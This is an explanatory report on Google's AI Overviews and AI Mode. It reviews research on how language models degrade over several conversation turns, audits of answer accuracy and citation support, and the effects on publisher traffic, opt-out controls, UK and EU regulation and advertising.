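
### How well do models handle several turns?

The best-known experiment found that language models perform much worse when people reveal what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 tasks into small pieces of information, and a model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem about a boy making snowballs while some melt, the user gradually reveals how many he makes, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

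Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers.

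The models also became less consistent. The gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. In additional tests on two models, the problem appeared even in two-turn conversations, the length of an Overview and one follow-up.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 93.0 when it received a complete task, 59.1 when it received the task in pieces, and 65.3 when the user also repeated all the earlier pieces at each turn. Restating the lawn question in full might therefore improve AI Mode's answers without making them as good as an answer to one complete question.

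Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both fell by about 35% on average. AI Mode ran on a custom version of Gemini 2.5 at the time, but Laban and colleagues tested the models directly, without Google Search. On the task most like AI Mode's work, summarising about 20 documents with citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 31.2 to 24.9 out of 100. On writing database queries, it fell from 97.3 to 43.8.

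Search follow-ups are also usually easier than these tasks. In the lawn conversation, the first question already has a useful answer, and the dog question asks for something new. The models Laban and colleagues tested couldn't solve their tasks properly until they had all the information. "And in winter?" is closer to those tasks, because it adds a condition that the earlier answer didn't consider.

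Researchers disagree about the cause of the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it mainly to models misreading what the user wants, and points out that the simulated users didn't correct wrong assumptions. Rewriting the users' messages to clarify their intent recovered much of the lost performance. A real person might object if AI Mode recommended a patio weedkiller, though Rosenthal and colleagues found that models handled such objections worse than ordinary follow-ups.

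Newer models still lose performance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Summarising documents was again among the tasks least affected.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier answers harm its final one. They replaced the earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but the effects were large in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement fixed 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

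So passing the Overview's text to AI Mode can carry a mistake into later answers, but without that text AI Mode can't determine what "these" refers to. The results favour keeping some earlier answers and dropping others, although Li and colleagues could identify the harmful ones only by removing them and checking the final score. They tested no Google model, and none of these experiments covered AI Mode or its current default model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

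### Did people prefer it?

When Google released the phone version in January, it offered one piece of evidence for the design, saying its testing had found that people prefer an experience that "flows naturally into a conversation" and that follow-ups with context make Search more helpful. Google gave no figures in the announcement and didn't say how many people took part, how it measured their preference or what the alternative was.

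How to interpret the result depends heavily on the alternative to the new path. If people otherwise had to open AI Mode and type the lawn question again, almost anyone would prefer the new path, whether or not they wanted a conversation. The result would be stronger evidence that they wanted a conversation if the alternative was an Overview that expanded on the results page.

Google may also have judged preference by what people did. If it counted visits to AI Mode, the "Show more" button would have raised the count on phones, because it also took people there who only wanted to read the rest of the Overview. PPC Land cites 2025 research with 70 people in which 88% clicked "Show more", though they typically scrolled through only 30% of the Overview. Most of those who clicked were probably not looking for a chat.

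Google's claim about context is easy to believe, since a follow-up like "and in winter?" is useless without it. The growth in follow-ups also suggests that many people like to keep asking. But Google made the statement in January with the phone version, and didn't repeat the claim when it extended the feature to desktop in May.

### Changes after May

In late August, some Overviews began to open fully expanded, with the "Ask anything" field already visible. Chris Long, co-founder of the search marketing agency Nectiv, noticed this on 27 August when he searched for "algorithmic". Schwartz got the same result the next day and, in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* (2026), compared the longer text to an AI Mode answer.

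The change seems to have been narrower than that comparison implies. Kerns found it on desktop whenever he asked Google to define something, while the same searches on his phone still showed a shortened Overview. Typing in the field opened AI Mode, but the Overview stayed on the results page. The change saved a click for people who only wanted a definition, but it made the page worse for those who wanted links, since many of the Overviews filled Kerns's whole browser window.

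Google then tried other ways to lead users from an Overview into AI Mode. In October, *Google AI Overviews Query Refinement Bubbles* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was testing buttons at the top of Overviews that appeared to narrow the search but opened AI Mode when clicked. In the lawn example, a button marked "Pet-safe" might look like a filter for the results page but start a conversation. In November, *Google tests table-style questions in AI Overviews that lead to AI Mode* (Patel, 2026) described a set of questions that ended in a button to AI Mode.

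Schwartz (2026) showed another version on 3 December in *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel*. In this version, an Overview contains a row of links, each of which runs a ready-made follow-up in AI Mode. He needed many tries to make it appear and didn't think it was particularly new. Ready-made follow-ups could avoid some of the problems with ambiguous wording, because Google can attach a full question to a short label.

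On 13 November, Schwartz reported a test that removed the "Ask anything" field, but Google doesn't seem to have been abandoning the path from Overviews into AI Mode. Four days later, Search Engine Watch published Patel's report of a new route into AI Mode, and Google was still promoting the follow-up path on its page about Search after Gemini 4 Carbon arrived that month. Hiding the field from a small group would let Google compare people who can continue from an Overview with people who can't, a comparison missing from its January announcement.

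## How reliable the AI answers are

The accuracy of AI answers matters more with the new box because it encourages the kind of question that triggers them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports on 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions and fewer than 10% of the rest. It appeared for 3% of two-word searches and 58% of those with six or more words.

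If someone continues from an AI Overview into AI Mode, a mistake in the first answer can affect the later ones. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, according to Bonk's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026).

### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a false statement, such as one Xu and colleagues found in an AI Overview that described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon. A page linked in the same Overview explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

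A statement can also be true even if the linked pages don't support it. Another AI Overview listed AXS, a ticketing site, as a place to buy Coachella festival tickets. None of the linked pages mentioned AXS, so readers couldn't use them to check whether the claim was right.

An AI Overview can give a correct answer without showing that its sources disagree. One dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, although its sources were split between 2023 and 2024. The omission hardly matters for a film, but a medical answer could leave out a dispute about a treatment in the same way.

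### The main audits

The most useful figures come from four audits. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes tests that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. Xu and colleagues checked the AI Overviews from their trending searches. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested AI Overviews and AI Mode for its risk assessment *Google Search: AI Overview & AI Mode* (2026). *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions.

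| Audit | Questions | Who or what graded the answers | Model in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb (Oumi) | SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, in late 2025 and early 2026 | AI models, with people checking a sample | Gemini 2, then Gemini 3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, March–April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, with people checking 100 verdicts | Gemini 3 by default |
| Common Sense Media | Over 2,600 prompts from child accounts, 19 May–1 July 2026 | The organisation itself | Gemini 3.5 Flash by default in AI Mode; unclear for AI Overviews |
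| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, 16–18 September 2026 | GPT-4.1, using doctors' criteria, and a separate model for citations | Unclear |

None of these audits measured the effect of the new box. Common Sense Media began testing on the day Google launched the box but didn't compare it with the old one. Agnoli and colleagues sent their questions through an automated service, so nobody typed them into the box or saw its suggestions.

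### How often the answers are right

With Gemini 3, 91% of the AI Overviews that Oumi could assess gave the correct answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports 85% for the earlier round with Gemini 2. Oumi graded only the answer to the question, so an AI Overview could add a false detail and still count as correct.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble real searches. It prefers a smaller, fact-checked version called SimpleQA Verified. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. That largely answers the complaint about wrong answers, but the questions could still be harder than the ones people usually ask.

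Searching the web seems to make the answers more accurate. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, which tests how well a model answers factual questions without searching the web. The 91% for AI Overviews is much higher, although AI Overviews may use a different version of Gemini 3.

Common Sense Media found that on settled facts, such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were accurate 85% to 90% of the time and AI Mode 90% to 100%. On news stories a few days old, both were fully accurate only about three-quarters of the time.

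The AI answers were less reliable when questions had false premises. AI Mode rejected the premise about 80% of the time, and AI Overviews only about half the time. One AI Overview gave a $400 million settlement as the final outcome of a US government case against TikTok that was still in court. Common Sense Media wrote these questions to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users get invented answers. Google disputed the group's report (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*).

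Agnoli and colleagues tested AI Overviews on health questions. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews made at least one of them. One claim to avoid was that blood tests every two weeks are enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. But when a question described an emergency, AI Overviews advised getting care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time.

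AI Overviews also earned only 54% of the available points for accuracy. Missing information, rather than false statements, accounted for 89% of the lost points. The doctors' criteria were written for somewhat longer chatbot answers, which puts short summaries at a disadvantage.

AI answers can still be dangerous because of what they omit. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the vast majority of the AI Overviews in that audit lacked basic medical safeguards.

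### Whether the links support the answers

AI Overviews are correct more often than their linked sources fully support them. In Oumi's test of Gemini 3, the linked sources supported 67% of claims, and 39% of AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across Gemini 3 and an older model, correct answers rose from 89% to 94% with Gemini 3, but answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

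Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of 98,020 claims, a much better result than Oumi's. For 7.0% of claims, no linked page mentioned the point. A linked page contradicted another 2.7%, and the sources conflicted on 1.4%. Part of the difference between the two results is probably because Oumi compared each claim with the passages that the links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched the full pages.

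The figure of 11% for claims without clear support may be too high. Xu and colleagues couldn't read linked social media posts and videos, and if those supported every claim that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also counted as errors because the linked page had changed before the check.

Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the linked pages supported 56.7% of cited statements in health answers, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the linked pages recommended.

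Questions that produced AI Overviews without links averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 words for those that produced Overviews with links. Overviews without links were also more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). If the new box leads people to describe their symptoms in more detail, they may get fewer sources to check. However, most searches are far shorter than these questions, and the share of Overviews without links fell from 9.4% to 5.8% when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer.

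AI Overviews on health questions scored about the same on accuracy and completeness whether or not they included links. One possible reason is that the model writes the answer mainly from what it learned in training, and the system finds matching pages afterwards.

### Disagreement that the reader doesn't see

The audits measure hidden disagreement least well. The 1.4% that Xu and colleagues found covers only conflicts between pages linked in an AI Overview, so it misses any view the system left out altogether.

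Common Sense Media argued that an answer combining many sources favours the points those sources repeat, so it can leave out a dissenting study. It rated 92% of answers about history adequate or better. But in 36 searches about Rosalind Franklin's role in discovering the structure of DNA, only one answer named systemic reasons why she didn't get credit. When testers repeated history questions, 43% produced materially different answers, and an ordinary user would see only one.

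The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Google has acknowledged that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", so an AI suggestion worded either way could influence the answer. In a more serious case, Australian researchers found that AI Overviews reinforced some conspiracy theories (Ramsay, 2026, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*).

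AI Mode does present both sides of some disputes. In May, the host of a radio programme asked it whether the US Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good for democracy. It listed arguments for and against, but the only link beside the arguments against was to an Instagram page, according to On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*

### What a 9% error rate means at Google's scale

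Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 13.7 billion a day. If AI Overviews appear on 13.7% of them, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, people see about 1.9 billion a day. If 9% of those are wrong, as in Oumi's test, people see about 169 million wrong AI Overviews a day.

Published estimates are higher because they assume that AI Overviews appear more often. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 600 million a day, which implies an AI Overview on half of all searches. TechSpot's figure of 57 million wrong answers an hour implies one on every search.

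All these figures also assume that ordinary searches produce errors as often as SimpleQA questions do. If the true error rate were 1%, the first estimate would fall to 19 million a day. That would still support the data scientist David Bader's argument, in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that the scale is more worrying than the accuracy rate.

### Since the glue and the rocks

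The best-known mistakes date from 2024, when AI Overviews advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Few serious web pages discuss eating rocks, so a joke can easily be the best match for such a search. Google calls such a shortage of serious pages a "data void". By March 2025, it had limited AI Overviews on nonsensical searches and improved its detection of satire. It has also replaced the underlying model several times since 2024.

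Those two examples are therefore poor evidence about Search in December 2026. Most of the errors found in recent audits are more believable, and a reader is less likely to notice an invented court settlement than advice to eat rocks.

### Control and opacity

Carolina Milanesi, an independent technology analyst, told NPR that people currently feel "in control" of which answer they accept and which product they buy, but will have less control as AI does more of the searching. Someone who asks Google to find a pair of Jordans may not know whether the AI compared shops carefully or picked one that had paid for placement.

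Her concern applies more to AI Mode than to the results page, where people can still scroll down to the links. Some evidence suggests that AI Mode could cost shoppers money. *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a study in which the same products were 21.6% more expensive on average in AI Mode than in traditional search.

Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at UCLA, said in the same NPR report, carried by Michigan Public, that Google's ranking was already "inscrutable to end users" and that AI adds another layer people can't examine.

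In October 2026, AI Mode wouldn't tell users in the United States who won the 2020 presidential election, though it answered correctly in several other countries. Google blamed a technical gap, but Molloy (2026) pointed out in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside the company could check that explanation.

### Google's case and how it tests changes

In its March 2025 explainer, Google argued that its AI answers are reliable because they build on its core ranking systems and link to supporting pages. It also said it holds sources to a higher standard on subjects such as health and money.

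The audits partly support this. Xu and colleagues found that the sites linked in AI Overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of results as a whole, though slightly less credible than the top three. About 30% of the linked sites didn't appear on the first page, which query fan-out could explain. Agnoli and colleagues found that, for health questions, AI Overviews relied more on commercial health sites and less on government and academic ones than the top five ordinary results did.

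Before Google launches an AI feature, human raters compare it with the current version of Search. They compare the results for random user searches on which the two versions differ, Todorovic said in the transcript published by Search Engine Journal. Even if raters prefer the new version overall, engineers may have to fix a pattern of bad results before launch. Google also has testers try to provoke harmful or false answers.

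These comparisons show which version is better, but not how often it is wrong. A version with errors in 8% of its answers could beat one with errors in 9% and still mislead many people. Google wrote in 2025 that factuality had improved greatly, but gave no error rate for AI Overviews or AI Mode.

### Do people check the links?

Most people probably don't check AI answers against their sources. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study that found users rarely do this with AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reported similar findings for AI Mode from a study that tracked more than 1,000 users.

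Clicks are only a rough measure of how often people check the AI's answers. Someone may open a link to buy something, or skip the links because they already know enough to judge the answer. Google says people who click from a page with an AI Overview tend to spend longer on the site, which could mean they read more carefully.

Links may make people less cautious. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people trust AI answers more when they include citations, even though citations didn't predict accuracy in their own audit. The health answers with links had 8.5 sources on average, so checking every claim could take longer than reading one good page from the ordinary results.

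## What happens to websites and advertising

Websites earn money from visitors, mainly through adverts and subscriptions, and many have long relied on Google to send those visitors. Publishers argue that AI answers reduce clicks and that follow-up questions keep people on Google longer. Fewer visits mean less income, so publishers produce less, and Search eventually has less good material to draw on.

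The May 2026 redesign made this argument more urgent. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google’s AI search overhaul* predicted that publishers would supply information to Google rather than be sites people visit. There is strong evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks, but the evidence gets weaker with each later step of the argument.

### Do AI answers reduce clicks?

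The most quoted figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. In February 2026, it found that the top-ranked page had a 58% lower click-through rate when an AI Overview appeared, according to PPC Land. In an April 2025 study of 300,000 keywords, Ahrefs had put the reduction at 34.5%.

Pew Research Center studied people's browsing instead and found that they clicked an ordinary link on 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, half the rate for pages without one, as Fortune (2025) reported. They clicked links inside the summary 1% of the time, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

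Google had a point about studies that compare searches with and without AI Overviews, because part of the difference in clicks comes from the kind of search. AI Overviews appear mostly on questions, and many questions have short answers. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may click nothing even without an AI Overview, while someone who types a shop's name will almost certainly click.

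Comparing the same searches before and after AI Overviews arrived also captures the effects of other changes, such as the growth of chatbots. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. After AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, search traffic fell in all three languages, although Google hadn't yet launched the feature in German or French. Anyone who studied only the English articles would have attributed the whole fall to AI Overviews.

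Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with both problems by running a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 people, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw the normal page. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

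On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks on ordinary links per search, and people whose extension hid it made 0.62. AI Overviews cut these clicks by 39.8%, according to the June version of the paper. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54% to 73%. On searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the extension itself didn't affect their behavior.

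The 39.8% loss applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were about 41% of the total. Averaged over all searches, it is about 0.1 clicks per search. The control group made 0.53 clicks per search overall, so AI Overviews reduced Google's total traffic to other websites by roughly 16%.

The site in first place loses more than the average site. In the April draft, when an AI Overview was at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23, a fall of nearly half. That is fairly close to Ahrefs' 58%, so Ahrefs may have been roughly right about top-ranked pages, despite its weaker method.

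Google's main reply is that the remaining clicks are worth more. Reid has called them "higher-quality clicks", from people who stay longer and are more likely to buy. Agarwal and Sen compared people who saw AI Overviews with people who didn't. They found no meaningful difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they pressed the back button. People who saw AI Overviews also rated Search no higher for satisfaction, quality of information or ease of use.

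The experiment is the best evidence on clicks, and it supports the publishers' position. But it did not cover phones or people outside the United States, and it ended more than three months before the new box arrived.

### Do conversations keep people on Google?

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for every search. Those who kept using it made 0.36 clicks to other sites per search, about a third fewer than the control group. They also rated their satisfaction with Search more than a point lower on a five-point scale.

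These results are less reliable because many people dropped out. Some installed other extensions to get the web-only page. Those who stayed were probably more comfortable with AI Mode than those who left. Also, nobody in this group had chosen AI Mode, whereas someone who asks a follow-up under an AI Overview has shown some interest in continuing.

Clicks per search may also be the wrong measure for a conversation. Suppose a person choosing a dishwasher asks AI Mode four questions, then clicks one link to a shop. That is 0.25 clicks per question, but the shop still gets a visitor. Researchers would need to count clicks per task to find out whether conversations reduce visits to websites.

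In the experiment, people searched about as often with AI Overviews as without them, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. This counts against Google's claim that AI features lead people to search more, at least for AI Overviews, though two weeks may have been too short for habits to change.

### From lost visits to lost income

Traffic from search was falling well before May 2026. Chartbeat, which measures readership for publishers, found that small publishers (those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day) had lost 60% of their visits from search engines over two years, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Medium-sized publishers had lost 47% and large ones 22%.

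Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years* reported that publishers' page views from Google Search fell 34% in a year, while their total page views fell only 6%. Visits from ChatGPT tripled but remained below 1% of traffic, too few to make up for the lost search visits.

Some well-known figures come from extreme cases. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by "as much as 89%" in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The Next Web's *Google’s AI search overhaul is great for Google* clarifies that the drop applied to some queries, so it doesn't mean that DMG lost 89% of its visitors.

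AI also isn't the only cause of the fall in publisher traffic. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that the number of people going straight to publishers' sites or searching for them by name was falling long before AI became a problem. AI Overviews can't easily explain the drop in direct visits, because they appear in search results, which those visitors skip.

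Publishers' income depends less on visits than their argument implies. Google's share of traffic to People Inc., the American owner of People and Travel + Leisure, fell from 54% to 24%, but the company's digital advertising revenue dropped by 3% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Most other listed media companies increased their digital advertising revenue.

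People Inc. reported the following August that visits to its main sites were down 22% on the year before. Its revenue from open automated ad sales still grew. Cross-Kovoor (2026), in *Open Marketplace Programmatic Revenues Grow*, attributed this growth to advertisers moving their money to better-quality sites. The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, found similarly mixed results among its members. Tobitt (2026), in *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit*, reported that their digital revenue had suffered but display advertising was the biggest area of growth.

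A large publisher can raise its prices, sell subscriptions or promote a newsletter. A one-person gardening site that earns a fixed sum per thousand views has fewer options. If it loses 60% of its visits from search, it may lose nearly as much of its income. Most small sites don't publish their accounts as large companies do, so the available figures probably understate the damage.

### Are publishers producing less?

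The best evidence that publishers are producing less is a handful of job cuts and sales. The UCLA Anderson Review cites Business Insider, which cut 21% of its staff after losing 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. But the first two years of that decline came before AI Overviews launched. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

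Job cuts don't show how much less a company publishes, or whether Search has less to draw on. A newsroom could drop either its quick explainers, which AI Overviews replace most easily, or its reporting, which costs more. Researchers could look for a drop in publishing by counting new pages on subjects where AI Overviews appear often and on subjects where they rarely do.

Google's reply, as Fox put it in May 2025, is that "from our point of view the web is thriving". That September, publishers seized on a Google court filing that said the open web was in "rapid decline" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Google got caught saying the open web is in 'rapid decline'*). Google said the filing meant display advertising on the open web, not the web itself. That would resolve the contradiction, but many of these sites pay their writers with money from display advertising.

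### Traffic since the new box

Publishers have reported larger losses of search traffic since May. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that publishers' traffic from Google Search was down 40% from a year earlier, compared with the 34% fall that Chartbeat found for 2025. In November, the American publisher Ziff Davis said its visits from unpaid Google results had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

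The new box may not explain the difference between 34% and 40%. An annual figure for the summer of 2026 covers changes since the summer of 2025, and the box existed for only the last few months of that period. In the same year, Google also began letting users continue from AI Overviews into AI Mode and changed its AI models several times. No published study separates the effect of the box from the effects of these other changes.

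Other recent figures need similar care:

- Search engines supplied 12% of page views for North American publishers in the third quarter, according to Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. A share can fall because other sources grow, and Chartbeat found that direct visits were growing.
- US visits to top news sites fell by 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*. The starting point was the month of a presidential election, and the figures include visits from every source.
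- Google traffic to eight leading British publishers is on course to halve by the third quarter of 2027, according to Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*. This is an AOP forecast, so it depends on the decline continuing.

*AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), by Seer Interactive, a marketing agency that tracks 53 brands, found that click-through rates had stopped falling in early 2026, before the redesign. A renewed decline after May would be a reason to suspect the new box. But Seer measured how often people clicked when a brand appeared in the results, while Chartbeat counted visits to publishers, so their figures can't be combined into one trend.

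### How a site can opt out

For the first two years of AI Overviews, site owners had no good way to keep their pages out. They could limit the snippets that Google showed, which also limited AI Overviews, but this made their ordinary results less attractive. Search Engine Journal notes that until 2026 no control let them block only the AI features.

Google has added a setting to Search Console, its free service for site owners. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, the setting lets a site withdraw from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. Google then stops using the site as a source for those answers and stops linking to it from them. Google says the choice doesn't affect the site's ranking in ordinary results.

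Some American accounts had the setting by July. *Google's generative AI search control*, a guide from the marketing company Something Inc., gives 31 August as the end date for the worldwide rollout. Changes to the setting generally take a few days to take effect, according to PPC Land.

The setting doesn't control everything that Google's AI does with a site, so an owner may need several controls.

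| What the owner wants | Control |
|---|---|
| Stay out of AI Overviews and AI Mode but remain in ordinary results | The new Search Console setting |
| Keep content out of Gemini training and out of answers in the Gemini app | Google-Extended, a separate control |
| Remove a page from Search altogether | A "noindex" instruction on the page |
| Keep products out of Google's shopping features | Merchant Center and Google Ads settings |

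The setting also can't bring back lost clicks. If a lawn care site opts out, someone who searches for a way to get rid of weeds still sees an AI Overview above it, written from rival sites. Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks because they were at the top of the page, whichever sites they drew on. They also found that links inside AI Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks, so a site that opts out gives up little traffic but probably gains little as well.

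If most good gardening sites opted out together, the answers would get worse and Google would have a reason to pay for their content. But each site does better by waiting for the others to opt out first. Neil Vogel, the head of People Inc., told Press Gazette in August that his company "would like to" block Google's AI features but was weighing that against the traffic it still gets from Google.

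### What Britain requires

British law now requires Google to offer such a choice. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the regulator that DMG Media complained to, imposed its Publisher Conduct Requirement on 3 June 2026. Most of the duties took effect on 3 December.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from the training and grounding of its AI services. Google must not lower a publisher's ranking in ordinary search results for opting out, or get around the opt-out by obtaining the same content elsewhere. "Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, so the rules protect a gardening site as well as the Daily Mail.

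From 3 December, Google must let site owners withhold a whole directory, such as a newspaper's recipe section. By 3 March 2027, it must also let them withhold single pages. A publisher could then withhold an expensive investigation from AI Mode but leave the page listing the publisher's opening hours available.

Google must also give publishers clear figures on how people engage with their content in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit that content accurately. It must explain how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its AI answers, though the notice doesn't explicitly require it to publish an error rate.

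These duties apply only to answers shown to people in the United Kingdom. Google has decided to offer its Search Console setting elsewhere, which the CMA could not have ordered. The duties are too new for anyone to judge how well Google complies.

The requirement doesn't make Google pay for content. The CMA expects publishers to negotiate better deals now that they can refuse, but the lawn care example shows why a refusal by one site may not worry Google much. The CMA said in evidence to Parliament that it would monitor payments and was ready to bring forward further measures if publishers didn't get "a fair exchange of value".

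Google has begun testing payments and licensing deals with some publishers, according to Abu-Fadel. Agarwal and Sen warn that large publishers are better placed to negotiate such deals than small ones, which have also lost the most search traffic.

### The European investigation

The European Commission opened a formal competition investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google gave itself an unfair advantage by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them opt out (Fortune, 2025). The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos for AI.

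The Commission promised to treat the case as a priority, according to EUbusiness, but it has no legal deadline and doesn't appear to have announced a decision in the year since. Google's new setting weakens the complaint that publishers can't opt out, at least from now on, but the complaints about payment and about the period before publishers had that choice remain.

### Adverts in a conversation

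Google has lost much less than publishers from the fall in clicks. In the experiment, people clicked on adverts about as often with AI Overviews as without them. These clicks were rare, at about two per hundred searches that triggered an AI Overview, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Seer had earlier found that click-through rates on adverts in searches with AI Overviews fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025. Other changes in Search over that period may explain much of the fall.

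Some advertisers seem to be buying the visits they used to get for free. The search consultant Aleyda Solis compared American searches for products such as headphones and jeans in January 2025 and January 2026, and found that text and product adverts made some of the largest gains in share of clicks.

Reid argues that longer questions should make adverts better, because they reveal more about what a person wants. Someone who types "dishwasher" might want to buy one, repair one or find out who invented it, but a person who asks for "a quiet dishwasher for a 45 cm gap, under 500 euros, delivered this week" is almost certainly about to buy. A shop with a suitable model should be willing to pay more for that person's click.

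But a detailed question rules out most advertisers. If only two shops sell a dishwasher that fits, they face less competition for the advert and may pay less for it. A person can also decide what to buy during the conversation, before seeing any adverts. Which effect is larger depends on how Google fits adverts into the answers.

Google began testing adverts in AI Mode in May 2025, below and within the answers. In January 2026, it announced a trial of Direct Offers, which lets retailers show a discount in AI Mode to people who seem ready to buy. Google labels its adverts as sponsored, as it does on the results page. This shows which products are paid promotions, but doesn't explain why AI Mode recommended the others.

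AI Mode still earns Google less than traditional search, so any gain from clearer intent hasn't yet made up the difference. That doesn't disprove Reid's argument, because Google may be showing fewer adverts in AI Mode while it works out what people will tolerate.

Alphabet's Search revenue growth slowed during 2026, which fits this account, but Search revenue in the third quarter was still about $6.8 billion higher than a year earlier. Alphabet doesn't publish AI Mode's revenue separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the slowdown AI Mode caused.

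If the 6.8% of searches that Similarweb attributed to AI Mode in October earned half as much as they would have on the results page, Google's Search revenue would be roughly 3.4% lower. The half is only an assumption, but if AI Mode keeps growing, Google will have a stronger reason to put more adverts into its answers.
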